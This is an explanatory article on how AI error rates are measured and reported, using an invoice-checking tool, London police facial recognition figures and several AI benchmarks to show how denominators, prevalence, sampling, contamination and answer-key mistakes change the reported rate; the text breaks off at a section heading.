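# Measuring and Reporting AI Error Rates on Domain Benchmarks and in Live Use

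## What an error rate says and what it leaves out

An AI system's error rate is the number of cases it gets wrong divided by the number it handles. Firms that sell AI for a particular line of work, such as reading medical scans or checking invoices, often measure this rate on a domain benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases from that field with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is the system's benchmark error rate. Buyers mostly want the live error rate, which is the share of real cases the system gets wrong over a stated period. The benchmark rate may not predict the live rate accurately.

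Suppose a vendor offers a large company a tool that either approves each incoming invoice for payment or holds it for a clerk. Some invoices are bad, meaning the company should not pay them as they stand, because they are duplicates, have wrong amounts or, occasionally, are fake. The vendor tested the tool on a benchmark of 250 bad invoices and 250 good ones. It approved 5 of the bad ones and held 5 of the good ones, which is 10 errors in 500 cases, or 2%. The company handles 40,000 invoices a month, so its finance director expects 800 errors a month. She may be right about the total, but she still doesn't know how many of those errors would be bad invoices approved and how many would be good invoices held.

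### Five parts of a complete claim

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cases, so it depends on what counts as an error. Suppose the tool holds a bad invoice but gives the wrong reason, calling it a duplicate when the amount is wrong. A scorer who looks only at the decision marks that as correct, but a clerk who spends twenty minutes looking for the duplicate would not. The same problem is well known in software. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) points to code-writing systems that do well on benchmarks where a program counts as right if it passes a set of tests, yet introduce security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of their solutions. A program can pass every test and still be insecure, so a system's error rate depends on whether the scorer also checks for vulnerabilities.

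An error rate also depends on the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one case. An invoice might have 20 fields, such as date, amount and tax number. If a tool misreads 2% of fields and its mistakes are independent of each other, about 33% of invoices will have at least one misread field (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the mistakes cluster on a few badly scanned pages, the share is lower. Either way, a tool with a 2% error rate per field is very different from one with a 2% error rate per invoice, and a vendor that reports the per-field rate has no commercial reason to point out the difference.

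The target population is the set of all real cases the error rate is meant to describe. For the company, it is every invoice that will arrive, including handwritten ones from small builders and ones in Polish. A vendor who tested only typed invoices from big suppliers has measured the error rate for just part of that population.

The claim also has to identify the exact system and its settings. Tools like this one typically give each invoice a suspicion score and hold every invoice that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad invoices but also holds more good ones. An error rate measured at one threshold on last year's model therefore does not apply to a different threshold or to this year's model, even if the product has kept its name.

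Finally, how many errors get through and how much harm each one does depend on the conditions of use, such as the quality of the scans, whether a clerk looks at each decision, and how much time the clerk has. A wrong hold on an invoice wastes a few minutes if someone checks every held invoice the same day, but if nobody does, a builder waits two months for his money.

With all five parts included, the vendor's claim would read roughly: "Version 3 of the tool made the wrong decision on 10 of 500 typed English invoices, half of which were bad. It ran at its default threshold, with no clerk involved. Each invoice counted as one case, and the verdict of two accountants counted as the right answer." That is too long for a brochure, which is partly why disclosure rules exist.

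### False positives, false negatives and prevalence

Even the full version of the claim combines two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alarm where nothing is wrong, which in this case means holding a good invoice. A false negative is a real problem that the system misses, which in this case means approving a bad invoice. On the benchmark, the tool held 5 of 250 good invoices and approved 5 of 250 bad ones, so both error rates were 2%.

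The effect of these rates in use depends on prevalence, the share of cases in which the thing looked for is present. The vendor built the benchmark with a prevalence of 50%, which is sensible for a test because a random batch of 500 real invoices might contain only a handful of bad ones to learn from. Suppose that 1% of the invoices the company receives are bad and, generously, that the tool keeps its two 2% error rates. Out of 10,000 invoices, 100 are bad and 9,900 are good. The tool catches 98 of the bad ones, but it also holds 2% of the good ones, which is 198. The clerks therefore receive 296 held invoices, of which only 98, about a third, are bad.

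In symbols, with prevalence *p*, false negative rate *a* and false positive rate *b*:

- error rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*
- share of alarms that are right = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*]

When *a* and *b* are equal, *p* drops out of the error rate, so the tool errs on 2% of invoices whatever the prevalence. The share of alarms that are correct still depends on *p*, as the figures for 10,000 invoices show.

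| Prevalence of bad invoices | Bad invoices caught | Good invoices held | Share of alarms that are right | Tool's error rate | Error rate if the company approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 100 | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 84% | 2% | 10% |
| 2% | 196 | 196 | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 200 | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

In the right-hand column, 1% of invoices are bad. A tool that approved every invoice without reading it would be wrong only about those, so its error rate would be 1%, half that of the vendor's tool.

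The company may still be better off using the tool than approving every invoice. Approving everything lets through 100 bad invoices in 10,000, while the tool lets through only 2 but wrongly holds 198 good ones. Leaving aside its price, the tool is worth using if a missed bad invoice costs more than about twice as much as a wrong hold. If some of the bad invoices are fraudulent, a miss probably costs far more than that. But making this comparison requires separate counts of the two kinds of error, which the 2% error rate combines.

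The finance director's 800 errors a month consist of 792 good invoices put on hold and 8 bad ones paid. Her multiplication worked only because the vendor's 10 errors happened to split evenly between wrong holds and misses. The brochure would have listed the same 2% error rate for any split, but the live rate would have changed. If all 10 had been wrong holds, the false positive rate would have been 4%, and at 1% prevalence the live error rate would have been 3.96%, or 1,584 errors a month. If all 10 had been misses, the live error rate would have been 0.04%, or 16 errors a month.

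Mondal and Bhardwaj cite the Epic Sepsis Model, widely used hospital software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Despite strong results in internal validation, it missed 67% of sepsis cases and alerted on 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj call those alerts incorrect, which treats the alert rate as an error rate. In the original 2021 study by Wong and colleagues, the 18% was the share of patients with any alert, right or wrong.

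### Errors per face and errors per alert

Police use of live facial recognition has led to a long public argument about what to divide the errors by. Cameras on a street scan passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the similarity score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert, and an officer decides whether to stop the person. An alert is false if the passer-by is not the person on the watchlist.

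London's Metropolitan Police published its annual report on live facial recognition on 31 October 2025, covering September 2024 to September 2025. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), its cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised 10 false alerts, an "exceptionally low false alert rate of just 0.0003%". Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, adds that the year's 203 deployments led to 2,077 alerts in all, a number the force's summary left out. The false alerts were therefore 0.48% of all alerts. Both percentages are correct, but the force divided the false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives a rate about 1,400 times lower than dividing by the number of alerts.

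The campaign group Big Brother Watch had criticised the per-face rate in 2023. It counted 175 matches since the force's first deployment in 2016, of which 150, or about 85%, were false, while the force quoted a false positive rate of 1 in 6,000 faces. The result looked very good or very bad depending on whether false matches were divided by faces scanned or by total matches. The group objected that a rate per face doesn't show how many alerts were right. If a deployment scanned 100,000 people, raised 17 false alerts and found nobody, the force could still report an error rate of 0.017%.

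Something close to that has since happened in a British Transport Police trial of facial recognition at busy London stations. By June 2026, the trial had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The table compares that trial with the Met's reported year, the Oxford Circus deployment of February 2020 that Big Brother Watch used as its example, and totals calculated from the row-by-row record in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which runs to 16 October.

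| Operation | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.081% | 87.5% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Met, January to 16 October 2026 | about 4.65 million | about 2,880 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

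The railway trial had the same error rate per face scanned as the Met. Its only alert at that point was false, which made its error rate per alert 100%, although a single alert is little evidence. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

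Prevalence explains most of this, because almost nobody who walks past a camera is on the watchlist. In the Met's year there was about one correct alert for every 1,450 faces, so the false positive rate had to be very low for correct alerts to outnumber false ones. Even at the 2020 Oxford Circus rate of 0.081% per face, three million faces would have produced about 2,400 false alerts, more than the year's correct alerts.

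The right denominator depends on who is asking. The rate per face tells a pedestrian how likely the system is to flag them wrongly. An officer looking at an alert needs the rate per alert, which is the chance that the alert is wrong. Problems arise when a police force answers the officer's question with the rate per face.

On the Met's recent figures, though, the critics' preferred measure, the share of alerts that are false, favours the force. South East Londoner, a local news site, reported that it fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, though the 2020 figure rests on just eight alerts at Oxford Circus and is shakier than it looks. Much of the old 85% also came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, which produced 95 of the 150 false matches. Big Brother Watch's own table lists 16 true matches and 3 false ones from January 2022 onwards. Police Professional's *Report calls for national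 police LFR coordination capability* reports more true alerts than false ones across all British forces in every year since 2022. An average over seven years of changing software and settings is a poor guide to the system now in use, which ran at a threshold of 0.64 throughout 2026.

The force also defends the system by describing how officers use it. The Metropolitan Police's 2026 statement *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* counts 12 false alerts "last year" and stresses that trained officers review every alert before acting and that no false alert had led to an arrest. Of the 10 people in the annual report, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. This is a fair point about harm, but it does not hold for every error the system has made. In February 2024, before the period covered by the annual report, the cameras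 wrongly identified a man named Shaun Thompson. Officers held him for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. An error rate gives his case the same weight as a false alert that an officer dismissed at a glance.

Critics and police also disagree about the numerator, the number of false alerts. The force's record has a column for "true alerts unconfirmed", and Big Brother Watch says its observers have seen people trigger alerts and walk on without being stopped, and that these were recorded as true matches. The column totals about 49 for 2026. If all of those alerts were false, the rate per alert would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%, which is nearly four times as high but still low. The record also gives the rate for one false alert among 12,308 faces at Uxbridge on 1 October as 0.00008%, which is a hundred times too low.

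Big Brother Watch (2025) raised a broader objection, that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The annual report's figures partly support this, since 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests, leaving more than half without one. But the watchlist also includes people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers stop to check that they are complying. An alert for one of them can be a correct match without leading to an arrest, and whether it counts as a success depends on what one thinks the cameras are for.

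Eight of the 10 people falsely flagged were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Eight in 10 is a share of the false alerts. To calculate an error rate for black Londoners, we would also need the number of black people who walked past the cameras, which is missing. The force is right that 10 cases cannot establish a bias, but they also cannot rule one out.

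With either denominator, the error rate leaves out the people the system missed. The 2026 record has no column for them, and could hardly have one, because nobody knows who on a watchlist of some 18,000 names walked past unrecognised. A hospital can find out later which patients had sepsis, but police with a van in Croydon have no similar way to check whom the system missed. Raising the threshold would cut false alerts but let more wanted people through, and the published rates would show only the drop in false alerts.

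### Benchmark questions, similar questions and live cases

People use the phrase "error rate" for three quantities that are easy to confuse. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces a February 2026 technical publication and distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Subtracting either from 100% gives an error rate. The third quantity is the error rate in live use.

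The invoice tool's error rate on the benchmark's own questions is 2%, and that figure has no uncertainty if the tool always gives the same answer to the same invoice. Its error rate on similar invoices is uncertain, because the vendor could have picked a different 500 in the same way, and the tool might have made 6 errors on them, or 15. NIST accordingly finds wider margins of uncertainty for generalized accuracy, and notes that two language models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider universe of similar questions. Statistical methods can estimate that margin, but they won't help if the vendor chose the invoices because they were easy to score, or had already tuned the tool on them.

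Suppose the vendor does show convincingly that the tool errs on about 2% of invoices like those in the benchmark. Those invoices are all typed and in English, and half of them are bad. The error rate in live use depends on the mix of invoices the tool actually receives, including kinds the benchmark never contained. It also depends on how people respond to the tool. Clerks who find that two out of three holds are false alarms may start releasing held invoices without reading them, and a fraudster who works out what the tool looks for will send something else.

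A low error rate on a benchmark's own questions does not imply a low rate on similar questions, and neither implies a low rate in live use. Extending the result to similar questions requires a sound account of how the test cases were chosen, and extending it to live use requires data from live use or a good argument about how the real cases differ. In a position paper, Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which AI systems that did well on standard tests disappointed in practice. They were looking for failures, so the cases show that the gap exists in several fields but not how common it is.

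A live error rate can also be lower than the one in the brochure. If all 10 of the invoice tool's errors had been missed bad invoices, the company would have seen a rate fifty times lower.

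## Building a domain benchmark from real cases

The finance director could ask the vendor for a benchmark that goes beyond typed English invoices, or she could build her own from the year of invoices her company has on file. To build one, she has to decide what the result is for, choose real cases that represent the work, record the right answers, and keep some cases secret from the vendor.

### The decision and the target population

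A benchmark is only useful if its result could change a decision. The director wants to know whether the tool can approve invoices without a clerk looking at them, so she needs its actual rates of misses and wrong holds. If she were choosing between two vendors, she would need to know only which tool made fewer costly errors, and a slightly unrepresentative mix of invoices would do as long as it didn't favour either tool. Almost any error rate looks acceptable to someone who has already signed the contract, so it helps to write down in advance which result would make her say no.

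Her target population is every invoice that will arrive while the decision stands, say over the next year. Nobody can sample next year's invoices, so she needs a sampling frame, which is a list of actual cases to draw from. Hers lists the 480,000 invoices from the past twelve months. A frame rarely matches the target population exactly. This one lacks invoices from any supplier who signs up next spring. If the accounts system stores only invoices that passed a first check, the frame also lacks the rejected ones, which are probably the most useful for testing a tool meant to catch bad invoices.

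She then lists the kinds of invoice in the frame. Useful kinds are those on which the tool might do worse, or on which a mistake would cost more. Sorting by the supplier's postcode would make a longer list without telling her anything. Suppose the company's 40,000 invoices a month divide like this:

| Kind of invoice | Invoices a month | Expected number in a random 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, in English | 30,000 | 375 |
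| Scanned or photographed, in English | 6,000 | 75 |
| Handwritten, in English | 2,400 | 30 |
| In other languages | 1,600 | 20 |

The vendor's benchmark contains only invoices of the kind in the top row, so its coverage is 75%. Nobody has measured the tool's error rate on the other 10,000 invoices a month.

### Where the cases come from

The best source is usually live records, sampled at random from the sampling frame. They include cases that nobody would think to invent, such as crooked scans and odd credit notes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own work in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that led its general index of AI capabilities. However, live records contain private information and go out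 of date, and somebody has to work out the right answers.

A convenience sample, meaning whatever cases are to hand, is much easier to collect. A folder of invoices that a clerk kept is enough to check whether the tool works at all. But nobody knows which population the folder represents, so an error rate measured on it applies only to those invoices.

Exam questions come with checked answers and often with human scores for comparison. But examiners wrote them to test people, which is a weakness when they are used to test models. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which is difficult for language models.

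Experts can also write cases from scratch. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes two benchmarks made this way. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law. Experts can imitate confidential work that no client would release, and can write the answer along with the question. However, Mercor also used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how different this made the tasks from ordinary legal or banking work. Harder tasks are good for ranking models that all do well on easy ones, but bad for predicting how often a model will be wrong in everyday work.

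Synthetic cases are generated by a program or a language model. The director could take 1,000 good invoices and change the total on half of them. She would know every right answer without paying an accountant, and she could include frauds that her company has never encountered. But a changed total is easy to spot if it no longer matches the line items, and a real fraudster makes sure the sums add up. Synthetic cases are most useful for kinds of cases that are rare in the records, and she should report their errors separately so they don't alter the overall rate.

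### What 445 published benchmarks did

Few published benchmarks sample at random from a defined frame. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for what psychologists call construct validity, or how well each benchmark could support its makers' claims about what it measured. They used a keyword search to cut 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences to 2,189, then a language model to screen out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

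Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their cases at random, and 7.0% drew all of them that way. Convenience sampling was more common, although Bean and colleagues give two different figures for it. Their recommendations put it at 27.0% of benchmarks, but their results list 12.3% that used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" that used it in part, or about 39% in total. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size.

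16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the other 84%, readers cannot tell whether a lead of one or two points is due to chance.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which buyers are most likely to see in a brochure. Vendors have more reason than academics to pick easy cases, so it would be optimistic to assume those benchmarks are better.

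Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Benchmark makers should define exactly what they are measuring, and stop unrelated skills, such as producing a particular file format, from affecting the score. They should sample cases that represent the whole task, and describe the faults of any older dataset they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the models' errors, and explain why the score matters outside the test. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they want makers to explain the ones they skip. They also say that a small, well-sampled set can be more valid than a large one. A finance director who can spare only two accountants may therefore still be able to build a valid benchmark.

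### Adding rare and costly cases

If 1% of invoices are bad, a random sample of 500 would include about 5 bad ones. Missing just one of them would raise the tool's false negative rate from 0% to 20%, so the test could hardly distinguish a good tool from a poor one on the most costly mistakes.

The director can solve this by drawing bad and good invoices separately. The year's records contain about 4,800 bad invoices and 475,200 good ones. If she draws 250 of each, each bad invoice has about a 1 in 19 chance of being selected, and each good one about 1 in 1,900. She has to record those chances so that she can later reweight the results to match the live mix. Without that adjustment, the results would reflect a company in which half the invoices are bad. She can use the same method to get 100 handwritten invoices instead of 30. If the company had only 20 fake invoices all year, she should include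 all of them.

The records list an invoice as bad only if somebody caught it, so a fake that fooled the clerks and the auditors is on file as good. The benchmark's bad invoices are therefore the ones that people can already detect, and these may also be easier for the tool to detect. Rechecking the 250 good invoices from scratch, including phone calls to suppliers, would help a little. But if 0.2% of the invoices on file as good are really bad, she would expect to find an average of only 0.5 bad invoices among the 250.

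### Writing and checking the answer key

Someone then has to record the right decision for each invoice. The director could have two accountants judge every case independently, without seeing the tool's output, and then settle their disagreements, which has its own difficulties.

Even a careful answer key contains mistakes, and they matter more as systems improve. Suppose the tool is really wrong on a share *e* of the benchmark invoices, the key is wrong on a share *k*, and the two sets of mistakes are independent. Each decision is either "approve" or "hold", so the tool and the key disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

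- measured error rate = *e*(1 − *k*) + *k*(1 − *e*)

If the answer key is wrong on 1% of cases, a perfect tool would score a 1% error rate, and a measured 2% would mean the tool was actually wrong about 1% of the time. But if the tool and the accountants tend to make the same mistakes, the measured rate can be too low, because an error that matches the key is scored as correct.

A fair check of the answer key would have the accountants look again at the vendor's 10 errors and at a random sample of the 490 cases that the scorer marked correct. Rechecking only the errors can lower the error rate but never raise it. For example, if 3 of the 10 turned out to be mistakes in the key, the rate would fall from 2% to 1.4%.

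When a system has to produce a piece of work, such as a program or a data analysis, more can go wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides such a task into an instruction, a reference solution, a scoring script and a computing environment. Each part may look fine by itself but contradict another. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data problems, the instruction names one data file and the reference solution reads a different one. In another, the system has to list drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings, but the scoring script searches for ordinary drug names, so a system that follows the instruction fails. Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review. Tu and colleagues suggest that task writers get attached to their own solution and forget that other people cannot see the choices they made in it.

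The BenchGuard tool gives a language model all four parts of a task at once. The model works out what the instruction requires, then checks whether the reference solution does that, whether the script scores it, whether the instruction is complete, and whether the environment can run it. It merges findings that share a cause and gives each a severity, a confidence level and the relevant lines of evidence. BenchGuard also runs simple automatic checks, and human experts decide which findings are real.

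BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed, including some that made tasks impossible. Their confirmation shows that these defects were real, but not how many others the tool missed. A better test used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Independent experts had revised 17 of them to fix 24 issues, even though BIXBench had gone through independent review before publication. Five language models together identified exactly the same cause as the experts for 20 of the 24 issues, while the best single model did so for 13.

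The models produced 383 findings, counting repeats, and many were not on the experts' list. Reviewing these took less than an hour. Most were minor or debatable, but a few looked like real defects. In one task, the reference program dropped two samples even though the instruction didn't mention removing them. All five models flagged this, and the experts had missed it. The whole audit cost under $15, so there is little reason to skip one, provided that someone competent reads the output.

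Defects like these often cause good answers to be counted as errors. Tu and colleagues also cite studies that found incomplete tests in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had passed programs that behaved incorrectly. A reader who knows only that a benchmark has defects therefore cannot tell whether its error rate is too high or too low.

### Contamination, repeated tuning and sealed tests

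Contamination means that a model has seen the test cases during training, so it can repeat answers from memory that it could not have worked out. Companies train language models on text from the web, so publishing a benchmark may be enough to contaminate it. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models scored significantly worse on new questions of the same type, probably because of contamination. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing a name in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. The director worries about her own test cases, because if her company tried the vendor's tool last year, the vendor may already have trained on her invoices.

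Repeated tuning can spoil a test even if none of its cases enter the training data. Suppose the vendor tries 100 versions of its tool on the same 500 invoices. Each version has a true error rate of 4%, so it should make about 20 errors, but some will make fewer by chance. If the versions' errors are independent, the best result will be about 10 errors, and the vendor can advertise a 2% error rate for a tool whose true rate is 4%. Real versions share many errors, which makes the effect smaller. A similar problem has affected Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. According to research that Kearns cites, companies reported their results selectively, which distorted the comparison.

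For this reason the director should hold back part of her benchmark. She might give the vendor 100 invoices to set the tool up and keep 400 sealed. All the invoices from any one supplier should go in the same part, since the tool could otherwise be tested on layouts it learned during setup. The vendor learns a little about the sealed invoices each time she shares a score on them, so she should test rarely and replace some of the invoices every year.

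In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a public programme of sealed tests. Organisations supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models on the hidden cases and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, which cover images from quantum devices (641 trials), pictures of human genetic variants (10,000) and images of public safety incidents (3,000). Only the genetics test uses an average error rate as its score. The programme started with results for a single example model.

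AITE makes it much harder to train on the test, and it tests every model on the same data with the same scoring. Vendors also cannot choose the test cases. But sealing a dataset does not make it representative, and cannot undo any exposure from before the owner handed it over. Sealing also makes mistakes in the answer key harder to find, because outsiders cannot read the cases, so someone with access has to run the kind of audit that BenchGuard performs. According to NIST's *FAQs*, results "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks", at least while the programme has so few datasets and tasks, so a good score on genetic variants would be no reason to trust a model with invoices.

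### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real freelance work. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those they could not test in a standard way. They advertised for freelancers in the remaining 43, recruited 358 people and collected 550 past projects, paying an average of $41 for each. After checks and some additions from other sources, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as at least as good as the professional's.

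The best scores have risen quickly:

| Date | Best system | Projects completed acceptably | Projects failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 84.2% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 58.7% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the mid-2026 score. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the November score, as well as 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

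Some of the early rise came from giving the models more time and better tools. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026 each had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised its drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the default of $50. Adding resources is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but the table does not separate their effect from improvements in the models.

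Missing cases can also change a score. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Fable 5's first result as 16.1%. That result covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have reduced the score to 14.6%.

Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 projects private to prevent contamination and describe those as the test set. But the scores in the table all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240 (6, 38 and 99), so they seem to include the 10 public projects. Those 10 could add at most about four percentage points, which hardly matters for a score of 41.3% but could have mattered a lot for one of 2.5%.

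The bigger limitation is the choice of projects. The index excludes work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Judges have to be able to see or hear the output, so the index leaves out back-end programming and over-represents multimedia work. Freelancers also chose which old projects to sell, and could sell only those they had permission to share. The projects do match a random sample of Upwork jobs in how long they took people to complete, but that is a useful check on only one characteristic. The set is also ageing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of these projects acceptably, but the share for all freelance work could be quite different.

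### Questions from practising doctors

The preprint *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) compared three general-purpose models with two AI tools made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 1,000 items from existing benchmarks. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), peer reviewers objected that the test was contaminated because the general models' training data included the answers. The researchers therefore added 100 real medical questions before *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026.

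CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a test that used questions doctors had asked a general-purpose model at work, with identifying details removed. Twelve clinicians rated answers from five AI systems and from Google's AI search summary without knowing which system had written them. Each answer was rated by three of the clinicians, for a total of 1,800 ratings. The general-purpose models did best, and the clinical tools did about as well as the Google summary.

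The general models also led on licensing exam questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives accuracies of 97.4% for Gemini, 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. Contamination is less likely to explain their exam lead because they also led on the real questions, but it could still have made their exam error rates too low.

The real questions also have a sampling problem, because they all came from doctors who had chosen to ask a general-purpose model. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses and a general model for tricky cases. If other doctors do the same, the benchmark contains too few of the questions that OpenEvidence usually gets. Spichak also reports a later preprint in which OpenEvidence beat the general models. Most of the preprint's questions came from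 OpenEvidence's users, and the company helped collect the data and paid the doctors who judged the answers. But OpenEvidence also won on the preprint's questions from an existing public benchmark, so the source of the questions cannot fully explain the reversal.

The *Nature Medicine* team published its scoring rubric and some sample questions but not the full set. Withholding the rest protects the questions from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are typical. UpToDate complained about this and about the lack of a clinical reference standard. The clinicians rated correctness alongside clarity, completeness and safety. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that this kind of holistic rating favours the more fluent general models. The study did not track patient outcomes. A hospital can use the ratings on the real questions to rank the systems,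 but not to estimate how often OpenEvidence would give one of its doctors a wrong answer.

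## Deciding what counts as an error and who judges it

An answer key that records "approve" or "hold" for each invoice is enough to score the tool's decisions. But the tool also gives a reason for each hold, and other AI systems write whole documents. No key can list every acceptable reason or document, so somebody has to decide whether each output contains an error, and two careful people will often disagree. The finance director can reduce the disagreement by writing down what counts as an error before anyone sees the results.

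### Writing an error definition

Most mistakes in an AI system's output fall into four categories:

- **Invention:** the tool cites an earlier invoice that doesn't exist.
- **Omission:** it fails to mention that the purchase order is missing.
- **Distortion:** it reads £1,250 as £1,520.
- **Wrong action:** it approves a bad invoice or holds a good one.

One mistake can belong to several categories. For example, a misread amount may cause an invoice to be wrongly held. Even if each invoice counts as one case, reviewers should record every mistake the AI makes on it.

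The definition of an omission needs the most careful wording, because a reviewer has to decide what should have been included. The director could require every hold to include the faulty field and the document it conflicts with. Without that requirement, one accountant will expect a full explanation and another will accept "amount wrong".

The definition also needs a rule for abstentions. Suppose a new version of the tool can reply that it cannot read an invoice. On 500 invoices, it abstains 40 times and makes 10 errors on the other 460. The vendor could report an error rate of 2.2% (10 of 460), 2% (10 of 500) or, if abstentions count as failures, 10% (50 of 500). A tool can lower the first rate by avoiding hard invoices, and the third counts a request for help the same as a wrong payment. Reporting 10 errors and 40 abstentions separately avoids both problems.

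Partly right answers cause a similar problem. On the vendor's benchmark, the tool correctly held 245 bad invoices. If it gave the wrong reason for 15 of them, its error rate is 2% counting only wrong decisions and 5% counting wrong reasons too. Half marks for a wrong reason would give 3.5%, which is not the share of invoices with any particular fault. Reporting the 10 wrong decisions and the 15 wrong reasons separately is again clearer.

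### Severity and materiality

An error is material if it could change what somebody does. Misreading a supplier's bank account number is certainly material, but misreading its fax number probably isn't. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026), a study of AI tools that write medical notes, grades errors on a three-level scale that the director could adapt. A critical error would plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety, a supporting error makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error has no plausible consequence.

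An average score can hide a critical error among many correct details. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, studied this problem in air traffic control, where a language model has to extract the callsign, altitude, runway and other items from a controller's instruction. They asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of item. The researchers used the answers to set weights of 1 for callsigns, runways and altitudes, 0.4 for radio frequencies and 0.2 for the name of the controller to contact.

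Weights alone don't solve the problem. In one example, a model got only the altitude wrong, and its weighted average was still 0.68 out of 1. Chang and colleagues therefore used a geometric average, which is roughly 0.00001 raised to the power of *s*, where *s* is the share of the total weight that the model missed. An output with the wrong altitude then scores 0.02, while one with the wrong controller name scores 0.39. Controllers rated 200 outputs for acceptability, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with this score, 0.59 with the weighted average and 0.44 with a standard score that treats all items equally.

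A score like this is useful for ranking systems, but it isn't an error rate, so the director can't multiply it by 40,000 invoices to get the number of mistakes. That calculation requires a separate count of errors at each grade.

### Blind double review

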